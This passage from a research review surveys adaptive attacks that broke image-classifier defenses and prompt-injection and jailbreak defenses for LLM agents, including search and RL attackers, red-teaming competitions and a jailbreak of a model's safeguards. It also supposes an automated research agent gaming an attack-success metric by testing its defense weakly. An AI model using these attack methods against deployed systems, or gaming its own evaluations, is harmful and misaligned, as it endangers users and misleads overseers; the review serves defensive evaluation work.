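These failures led more defenders to test against adaptive attacks. Almost none did in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this had solved the problem. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and got past all of them with well-known techniques. The developers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

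The table gives robust accuracy for four defenses on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of about 0.031. Athalye and colleagues re-measured thermometer encoding and PixelDefend, and Tramèr and colleagues re-measured the other two. The claimed figures are the ones these two teams quote from the original papers.

| Defense | Claimed robust accuracy | Re-measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
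| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image toward more typical ones before classifying it | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes, which combine many yes-or-no classifiers | 57% | under 5% |

Adversarially trained models were less robust with thermometer encoding or k-winners-take-all than without them. In each case, the added component weakened the attack used in training, so the model never learned to resist a strong one.

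The k-winners-take-all defense masks the gradient by design. It keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to an image switch whole groups of outputs on and off. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image.

The defense based on error-correcting codes masked its gradients by accident, because its implementation took logarithms in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable. The original paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a limit at which an attacker can turn every image into the same plain gray square. No classifier can tell which of ten kinds of object a gray square originally showed, so the attack must have been failing. The developers had read the same results as evidence against gradient masking.

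Sometimes the attack used to test a defense had stopped too early. Another defense trained several networks to disagree about which wrong labels were likely, and its developers reported 48.4% robust accuracy against 10-step attacks at a limit of ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues started with the same code and trained networks. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. With three random starts per image, it fell to 7%. They then repeatedly ran a different kind of attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original, which reduced accuracy to zero. The developers had tried many attacks, but several were close variants of PGD and failed together.

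Defenders also made mistakes with attacks they wrote themselves. The developers of one detector left the sign function out of the update formula in their version of PGD. Gradients can be extremely small when a classifier is confident, so without that function the attack may barely change the image. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one common measure of error and more than 32% of the time with another, although the two usually differ by only a few points. The developers told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left the function out on purpose. A simpler attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero without ever setting off the detector.

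Even careful work could fail. Tramèr and colleagues thought that the developers of one detector, built from adversarially trained models, had "done everything right", and they expected it to hold. They then noticed that the developers had tested it with an attack designed to fool every part of the detector, when fooling one part was enough. A corrected attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

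Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier attack papers were partly to blame for defenders' evaluation errors, because those papers described the finished attack but not the failed attempts that led to it. Defenders then reused the attack and called it adaptive, although it had been adapted to a different defense. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that no automated tool could test a defense thoroughly. They noted that AutoAttack, the best such tool at the time, had only partly broken two defenses that their own attacks broke completely. Their conclusion was about fixed attack programs, and they reached it before AI agents could read a paper and write a new attack on the defense it described.

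### Errors that an automated researcher would repeat

Suppose an AI agent runs the research loop with a fixed attack program as its test and is told only to lower the measured attack success rate (ASR). It would almost certainly repeat the first error, testing against an attack that nobody has adapted to the defense, because the attack program is fixed. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. The agent's loop amounts to a search for such a defense.

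Masking the gradient is also easier than achieving real robustness. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues needs seven extra gradient computations for every batch of images, and it lowered accuracy on unmodified images by about eight percentage points. Defensive distillation needs only a second round of training and a choice of one constant, the temperature. On handwritten digits, its developers measured an attack success rate of 91% at a temperature of 1, 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. A hill-climbing agent would raise the temperature to 100 within a few experiments and have no reason to doubt the result. The black borders of MNIST images could similarly mislead an agent that worked only on that dataset.

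If an automated researcher can change the attack's settings, the easiest way for it to lower the attack success rate is to reduce the number of steps. Locking the settings, as Karpathy did with his evaluation code, prevents this. But a defense that merely slows the attack down will still score better under a fixed number of steps, and a loop with five minutes per experiment doesn't have time for many. Athalye and colleagues argue that such a defense has gained nothing, since an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one still succeeds.

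The agent would also be testing its own defense, and it would have a stronger incentive than most people to test it weakly. A human developer knows that Carlini or someone like him may break the defense within a year, and so has a reason to look for a successful attack first. An agent scored only on a low attack success rate (ASR) would make its own results worse by finding a better attack.

An agent could be more careful than people about routine checks. It could test every candidate for all five signs of a masked gradient with little effort, which would have exposed the flaws in thermometer encoding and error-correcting codes before publication. But somebody has to ask for the checks, and a defense can pass them and still fail, as did the detector that fell from 30% to 11% after showing no sign of gradient masking.

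## Did standard attacks and leaderboards produce lasting progress?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no fixed program could test every defense thoroughly. But many of the mistakes they found were routine, such as using too few steps or a badly chosen step size, and a program can catch those. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a program that runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every classifier. Later that year it became the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defenses. The best robust accuracy there on CIFAR-10 rose from about 60% to 74% by 2024, and most of that gain seems real.

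### AutoAttack

AutoAttack's version of PGD adjusts the step size during the attack. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the classifier's error, or if the highest error found so far has stopped rising, it halves the step size and resumes from the image that produced that highest error.

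Two of the four attacks are this version of PGD with different measures of error. One uses cross-entropy, the usual measure, whose gradient vanishes when a classifier's raw scores are very large, as in defensive distillation. The other uses a ratio of differences between scores:

DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct label, the maximum is over the wrong labels, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so a defense can't hide its gradient by inflating its scores. (AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong labels in turn.)

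The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help. A classifier gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that did not use randomness. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had run PGD from 180 starting points per image. Several defenses whose developers had claimed record robustness scored lower than the 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 44.04%.

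Using several attacks mattered, since one classifier had 89% accuracy against AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack but 0% against its DLR attack. Even so, Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defenses.

### RobustBench's rules

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Flammarion and colleagues (2020) wanted to compare defenses without designing a new attack for each one, so they restricted which defenses could enter. A classifier must have gradients that are generally nonzero, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimization procedure while classifying. The first rule excludes thermometer encoding and the second excludes random resizing. Defenses that break these rules usually make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. But the rules can also exclude useful defenses, since randomness sometimes helps, as Croce and colleagues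 acknowledge.

Developers must also publish a paper and share the trained model. The organizers then run AutoAttack themselves.

Each leaderboard has a fixed threat model with white-box access. The main one for CIFAR-10 uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which caps the change to each pixel value. Another uses an ℓ₂ limit of 0.5, which caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The organizers later added leaderboards for CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

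Anyone can submit an adaptive attack on a leaderboard entry. If the attack lowers the entry's robust accuracy, the leaderboard shows the new figure as "best known" beside the AutoAttack figure. RobustBench invites these attacks partly to stop developers from fitting their defenses too closely to AutoAttack. The software also automates one check for gradient masking by printing a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished.

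### How the best score rose

The table gives the best score on CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, after any adaptive attacks. The first row is the baseline from before the leaderboard existed.

| Date | Best robust accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 model, measured in 2020 | 44.04% | Adversarial training with PGD |
| October 2020, at launch | 59.53% | Extra unlabeled images |
| Late 2020 | 65.87% | Extra images and a larger network |
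| 2023 | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic images and a modified network |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images, a still larger network and more training |
| April 2026 | 73.71% | No change |

All of these models use adversarial training, and most of the gains came from training with more data and more computation. Closely related entries on RobustBench show roughly how much each contributed. The network that set the late 2020 record scored 57.14% when trained without extra images and 65.87% with them. A smaller network from the same paper, also trained with extra images, scored 62.76%, so the larger network added about three points.

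Synthetic images come from a generative model, and their quality matters as well as their number. One network design trained on 100 million synthetic images reached 63.38% in 2021. In 2023, other researchers trained the same design on 20 million images from a better generator and reached 67.31%.

Accuracy on unaltered images rose too, from 87.14% for the model of Mądry and colleagues to 93.68% for the 2024 record holder. Robust models are still less accurate on such images than ordinary classifiers, however. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the leaderboard's ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65%, while the best ordinary classifier had reached 99.5%.

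### Scaling laws and the gap to people

The 2024 record came from a study of how far more data and computation could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted formulas for the classifier's error. With perfect synthetic images, the main ones reduce to

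L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, E, is the error that would remain however large they became. With imperfect images, E is higher, so a poor generator limits the result even if it produces unlimited data.

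The formulas implied that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, used the same amount of computation, and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. With more computation, they reached 73.71%.

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is roughly a billion times the computation used to set the record, so the estimate is a very long extrapolation. It also assumes training methods don't improve. The researchers concluded that scale alone was impractical and that more efficient methods would be needed.

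To estimate human performance, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best model. They got about 64% right on average. If people would correctly label every image the model got right, human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is suggestive, but three researchers are a small sample. AutoAttack had also designed the changes to fool the network, and people might do worse against changes designed to fool them.

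After adding GPT-4's answers to their own, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the original object was no longer recognizable. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like a different object, and most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network. Changes within the 8/255 limit can evidently alter the correct label, even though the limit is supposed to be small enough to preserve it.

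Removing the invalid images raised the model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, but the gap stayed at about 17 points. Flawed test images make 100% an unrealistic target, but they don't explain this gap.

No one has broken the record since. Bunzel's July 2026 survey found no CIFAR-10 entry on this leaderboard dated after 2024. The cost of further scaling is one likely reason, but a leaderboard only shows results that researchers submit, and many have moved on to language models.

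### Scores that later fell

Adaptive attacks have hardly changed the scores of entries that rely on plain adversarial training. For eleven CIFAR-10 entries, an additional attack run by the developers lowered the AutoAttack score by at most 0.13 points. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench reports that a newer attack lowered the leading score from 42.67% to 42.66%.

Entries that add a new component to an existing robust model have done much worse. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the internal signals of a network that someone else trained. A second method adds a neural ODE, a component that transforms the image's features according to a differential equation. The table compares each modified model with the original.

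| Addition | Original model | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 record holder | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on the 2023 record holder | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE on a 2021 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every case, the modified model scored one to five points above the original under AutoAttack but below it under a stronger attack. Neither of the stronger attacks required a new idea. Against MeanSparse, the attackers used the kind of smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used on thermometer encoding. Against the neural ODE, they combined AutoAttack with images altered to fool the original model.

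RobustBench's automatic warning flagged the neural ODE and a version of k-winners-take-all, whose score fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the organizers ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one. The warning did not flag MeanSparse, so an unflagged score can still be too high. For many entries, the "best known" figure equals the AutoAttack figure only because nobody has submitted a stronger attack.

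Researchers can also keep citing a score after someone has corrected it. Bunzel describes MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%, although the leaderboard lists the model's best known accuracy as 73.10%.

### What a fixed test offers an automated loop

RobustBench came close to giving researchers the fixed score that an automated loop needs. It standardized the threat model and the attacks, so one group could build on another's result and know whether it had improved on it. The improvements also look suitable for automation, because choosing the network size, the number of training images and the generator largely means running many experiments and comparing numbers.

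Compute is a problem, since training the record holder took more than 10²¹ operations. But an agent could save compute in the same ways Bartoldson and colleagues did. They used scaling laws and smaller runs to decide which larger runs to try. They also scored most of their experiments with 40 steps of PGD, which takes much less compute than AutoAttack and gives results about one point higher, and saved AutoAttack for the final models.

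The same agent would have accepted all four additions in the table. Their false gains were about as large as the real gains at the top of the leaderboard, where the record rose by only 2.64 points between 2023 and 2024. The score stayed useful because the entry rules excluded the defenses most likely to inflate it, and because people kept designing attacks against suspicious entries.

Developers can automate some of the work of building stronger tests. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes AutoAE, a program that chooses which existing attacks to combine. Croce and Hein had picked their four by hand. But AutoAE's combination is still fixed once chosen, and a later defense may interfere with every attack in it.

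### Small pixel changes and real attackers

The more basic objection is that the leaderboard measures protection against an attack that few people would use. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. He can crop the picture, rotate it, change its colors, cover part of it or use a different one. He also rarely has the white-box access that attackers are given in the test. Croce and colleagues accept much of this criticism, calling robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient and warning that a good score doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to deploy.

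Small pixel changes are easier to justify as a research problem. The limit on their size is precise and a program can enforce it, and a classifier that fails this test is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom. The evidence is mixed on whether success on the test helps against other kinds of changes.

Croce and colleagues tested the leaderboard's models on CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions such as blur and noise, on a newly collected test set, and on similar images from another source. Models with higher robust accuracy tended to label more of these images correctly and to resist small pixel changes better on the new images. Their better labeling may partly reflect better classifiers overall, because robust accuracy and ordinary accuracy often rose together. No attacker chose the corruptions or new images to exploit a model's weakest point.

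Models trained for ℓ∞ robustness were generally worse than ordinary ones at recognizing when an image belonged to none of the categories they were trained on. Their confidence scores were also less reliable, differing from their actual accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 points for an ordinary classifier. This was mostly because the robust models' confidence was too low. A simple rescaling of the scores removed much, but not all, of that difference.

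Resistance to one kind of deliberate change carries over less dependably to other kinds, as the early models of Mądry and colleagues showed. Croce and colleagues listed robustness to unseen kinds of change as a long-term goal. MultiRobustBench, a separate leaderboard, therefore tests each CIFAR-10 model against nine kinds of attack, including elastic distortion and recoloring, at 20 strengths. It ranks models by both their average and worst results, because an attacker who can choose among the nine will use whichever works best.

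## How well have defenses for language models held up?

AutoAttack let image researchers expose many weak defenses with little computation. Developers of defenses for language models had nothing as dependable. Most either replayed a fixed list of old attacks or ran a general-purpose attack program with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues considered this worse than the practice of image researchers a decade earlier. In 2025, outsiders adapted their attacks to published defenses and broke nearly all of them.

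### Eight defenses in early 2025

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses against prompt injection. Three were designed to detect injected text. Four changed what the model read, for example by paraphrasing outside text or repeating the user's request after it. The last retrained the model on attacks that had failed. The researchers tried all eight on an agent built on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, and six on an agent built on Llama 3 8B. In each of 100 test cases, the attacker wanted the agent to harm its user directly or steal the user's data.

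With no defense, ready-made injections succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Retraining lowered Vicuna's rate to 12%. Zhan and colleagues then optimized an attack against each defense, and every attack succeeded in more than half of the cases. One detector, a small classifier from Protect AI, had flagged 61% of the original injections but flagged only 1% of the adaptive ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

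Adapting the attacks to the defense made them much more likely to succeed. When the researchers optimized attacks on the Llama agent without regard to its paraphrasing defense, 8% succeeded, compared with 54% when they took the paraphrasing into account.

These attacks needed white-box access to the model and the defense, and the two models tested were small, so the results are weak evidence of how a large commercial agent would fare. Zhan and colleagues also didn't test combinations of defenses.

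### Twelve defenses of four kinds

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, released a broader test in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. They chose twelve defenses of four kinds:

- Prompting defenses add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimized against known jailbreaks.
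- Training defenses teach the model to resist examples of attacks. These were Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.
- Filtering defenses use a separate model to screen text. These were the Protect AI detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspicious text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and flags any action that the agent takes in both runs, since the outside text must have prompted it.

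The researchers used four kinds of attack. Gradient attacks adapted the methods used on images. Reinforcement learning trained an attacker model on the results of its own attempts. Search attacks had a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth kind was human red-teaming. For each defense, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. They also gave the reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of the paper describing the defense.

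The table covers the defenses that were attacked with search in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as handling messages and booking travel. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) of AgentDojo's fixed attack, followed by that of the adaptive search. Meta-SecAlign has its own column because it is itself a model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. The last column gives the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini completed with each defense in place.

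| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta-SecAlign | Tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% | 72% |
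| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% | 58% |

Meta-SecAlign's developers had claimed an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, compared with 96% under adaptive search. (AI agents later discovered further attacks on it.)

Many of the low scores on the fixed attack had little to do with the added defense. That attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so a developer who tested there would have reported 0% for a defense that did nothing. Spotlighting's 1% was measured on Meta-SecAlign, which scored 5% without it. On Gemini, Spotlighting scored 28%. Mia and colleagues argue that researchers should credit a defense only with the security it adds to the model's own resistance. By that standard, the two prompting defenses lowered the adaptive attack success rate on Gemini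 by one and five percentage points.

GPT-5 Mini held up better than the other models, and Spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks on it from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger attack budget would break it too, but they didn't demonstrate this. On Gemini, PIGuard was the most effective defense, but 71% of adaptive attacks still succeeded, and Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as before.

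The remaining defenses did no better. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it redirected the model to a different task about as well as it would have with no defense. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases with no information about the defense, and in 95% with a full description of it.

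As with image classifiers, training on a fixed set of attacks didn't protect the models from new ones.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank defenses, because they tested each one largely as its developers had. The rows of the table use the same benchmark and attack, so they are easier to compare, although the Protect AI row leaves out some tasks that the detector made impossible. The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

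They left out defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text. Their attack was bound to fail against these defenses in most of the chosen scenarios, because the injected text arrives too late to change the plan. Such defenses work only for some tasks and make the agent less useful, but they were the most likely to withstand the test. The test also left out Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a jailbreak filter that people had already red-teamed for thousands of hours.

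### Why automated search is weaker on text

PGD works well on images because an attacker can change a pixel value by a tiny amount, and the gradient shows whether to raise or lower it. There is no such small step between two words. A gradient attack on text has to find the best direction in the model's internal representation of words and then jump to a real word nearby, where the gradient may no longer be accurate. A slight change of wording can also alter the model's response unpredictably.

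The attacker also needs a quantity to maximize. An image classifier's error can be calculated exactly, but no formula measures how harmful a piece of text is. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain that attack programs therefore aim for a substitute, such as getting the model to begin its reply by agreeing to help. Even then, the search is so inefficient that it is close to random guessing. Many of the best attacks rely on persuasion or a long conversation, which people handle more easily than programs do.

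If a program's attempts are scored only as success or failure, it can't tell which failed attempts came closer to succeeding. Nasr and colleagues dealt with this by having another language model rate each failed attempt from 1 to 10. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training defense for agents, reports the same problem with a published reinforcement-learning attack. The attack's reward stayed at exactly zero against most combinations of model and defense, so it learned nothing in those cases. *RAISED* rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness. An unattended research loop would have recorded an attack success rate of 0% and kept the defense.

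A more detailed score creates a different problem. In one of their experiments on StruQ, Nasr and colleagues rewarded the attacker for making a chosen phrase more likely to appear in the model's output. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This raised its score without showing how strong the defense was.

### People and programs on the same scenarios

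Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and the participants broke every challenge. In 29 scenarios, the participants and the search attack faced the same combination of task, model and defense. The search attack succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, and at least one participant succeeded in every one. Together, the participants also needed fewer queries than the search attack.

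This comparison favors the people, because many of them tried each scenario independently while the search ran only once. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have done better. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. In 2025, the search was roughly as good as a strong individual but clearly worse than a large group.

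Automated attacks were good enough to rule out most of the twelve defenses, so a research loop with no human attacker could have used them to discard weak ideas early. But the automated search failed in about nine of the 29 scenarios, and people broke the defenses in all of them. A loop that kept adjusting a defense until the search failed could have ended with an attack success rate of 0% and a defense that people could still break.

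The automated attacks still relied on people to choose the type of attack, write a scoring function suited to the defense, and check the successes by hand.

### A larger competition and a stronger program

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. Participants hid text in something that an agent would read, such as an email or a code file. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and every model was vulnerable.

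The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates look low because they count every attempt, including those by beginners. The results are much less reassuring when counted by scenario, since participants broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37.

For each model, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. But they could reuse a successful attack with small changes, so the steady growth doesn't imply that they kept finding new ones. One group of almost identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

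Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus also worked on every other model, at rates of 44% to 81%, but those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, never worked on Opus. A developer who tested Opus with attacks collected from Qwen would therefore have measured an ASR of 0% for a model that people had broken in a third of the scenarios.

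Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers usually don't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Better attackers with the same access could still have broken more scenarios. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

Newer models resist these attacks much better. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that attacks carried over from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They take this as a sign that human red-teaming may be close to saturation. This is weak evidence, because replaying old attacks is a static evaluation and doesn't show how well people could attack the new models if they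 were able to study them.

The program that Kurakin and colleagues built broke the new models. It runs 16 AI agents that share notes and their best attempts, and it allows up to 320 attempts per scenario. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the program succeeded against Argon itself in 34% of 100 scenarios, against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90%, and against three leading open-weight models in 99%. Within the first 150 attempts, it broke Argon in 13% of scenarios, but it never succeeded with three weaker Gemini models as attackers, so a tester with access only to those models would have measured an attack success rate of 0%.

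These rates don't carry over directly to deployed products, because Google DeepMind's researchers had switched off the defenses around its models. The attacker's goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so the model couldn't resist by recognizing danger. In a smaller test with Google's surrounding defenses switched on, a different attacker model broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. No people took part in either experiment, so it is still unclear whether programs are now better attackers than people. But a loop in late 2026 can use a far better automated attacker than it could a year earlier.

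### Why robustness is harder to define for language models

Even with a stronger attacker, researchers still have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Rando and colleagues argue that defenses for language models are harder to define, build and evaluate than defenses for image classifiers, and that another decade of research may produce little meaningful progress.

Researchers can compare defenses for image models within an agreed limit on pixel changes. Jailbreaks have no comparable limit, because giving harmful help is a failure whatever the user typed. If the weights are public, an attacker can retrain the model too. Researchers must also decide which successful attacks are trivial, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied.

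Automated judges cause a further problem when a defense filters a model's output with something similar to the judge. The defense and the judge will then miss the same harmful responses, so the measured attack success rate may be close to zero even though some harmful responses get through. Companies also change commercial models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat a test on the same system.

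Zhan and colleagues point out that in prompt injection, a program can check whether the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, which is more objective than judging whether a text is harmful. That makes prompt injection better suited than jailbreaking to an automated loop. But the check has to cover more than the agent's final response, because Mia and colleagues found that a defense can clean up that response while the agent's plans, memory or use of tools remain unsafe.

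The claim of no progress also seems too strong for the models themselves. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted an attacker in 1% of 100 scenarios, and Gemini 4 Argon resisted the same attacker in 66% of them. That improvement is too large to dismiss, but the comparison doesn't identify what caused it, because Argon is both newer and more capable and its own developer ran the test.

### Defenses tested in 2026

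Outsiders have so far run few adaptive tests of defenses published in 2026. *MINE* (2026) proposes a defense that removes suspicious passages from a document before the model uses it. The paper tests this defense against one attack of its own, designed with full knowledge of the method, and reports that no other defense was usable against that attack. Such a test is better than replaying old attacks, but nearly all the image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had been published with a similar one.

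*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested a group of existing defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. For each defense, the researchers took the highest attack success rate from a set of fixed attacks and from a set of adaptive ones. Across defenses, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks. These increases are much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, but weaker attacks could explain that as easily as stronger defenses.

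*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to protect secrets given to a model from an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held was ordinary application code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

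This filter's task was unusually easy because its programmer knew exactly what it had to protect. Nobody can write a comparable rule for harmful advice in general. Still, the example suggests that a defense is more likely to last if its decision doesn't depend on a language model the attacker can influence.

CaMeL and Progent, which restrict an agent's actions, apply the same idea to a wider range of tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing them against an attacker who knows their rules. According to the paper, it was unknown as of June 2026 whether such defenses would withstand a strong attack optimized against them.

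## How long does a defense last, and does that measure progress?

Almost every defense described so far failed once somebody studied it closely, so counting broken defenses can't show whether newer ones are better. Time to break might show this, because it can rise even if every defense eventually fails. It is the effort or calendar time from a defense's release to the first attack that defeats it by a stated standard.

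Delay is useful in itself because it gives governments and companies time to prepare. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that the cost of building a model with any given capability has fallen quickly. Dangerous capabilities will therefore become harder to keep behind safeguards, but strong defenses on the leading models can still postpone the point at which misuse becomes cheap.

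### Days, hours, queries and dollars

Researchers count time to break in four units:

- Calendar days measure how long people could rely on a defense. They also depend on when somebody got around to attacking it.
- Expert hours measure the human work of finding an attack. An hour from a specialist is worth much more than an hour from a beginner.
- Queries count the attempts sent to the defended system. They matter most to a company that can limit or ban suspicious accounts, but they leave out any work the attacker does on his own computer.
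- Money puts people and programs on one scale. Computing prices change, though, so $100 buys a different attack from one year to the next.

The same break can look very different depending on which of these units is used. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a filter on its Claude model and find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many forbidden requests. Participants found one in a week, or about 3,700 hours of work, or more than 300,000 conversations, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 in prizes.

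### What counts as broken

Measuring how long a defense lasts, in any unit, is not much use until the tester has decided what counts as a break. A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 shows why. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon found a way to make the model look for security holes that its safeguards should have kept it from finding. The US government responded with export restrictions, and the model was unavailable for three weeks. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same holes. Fable 5's safeguards failed quickly if any forbidden output counts as a break, but they may not have failed at all if a break has to give the attacker something he couldn't get elsewhere.

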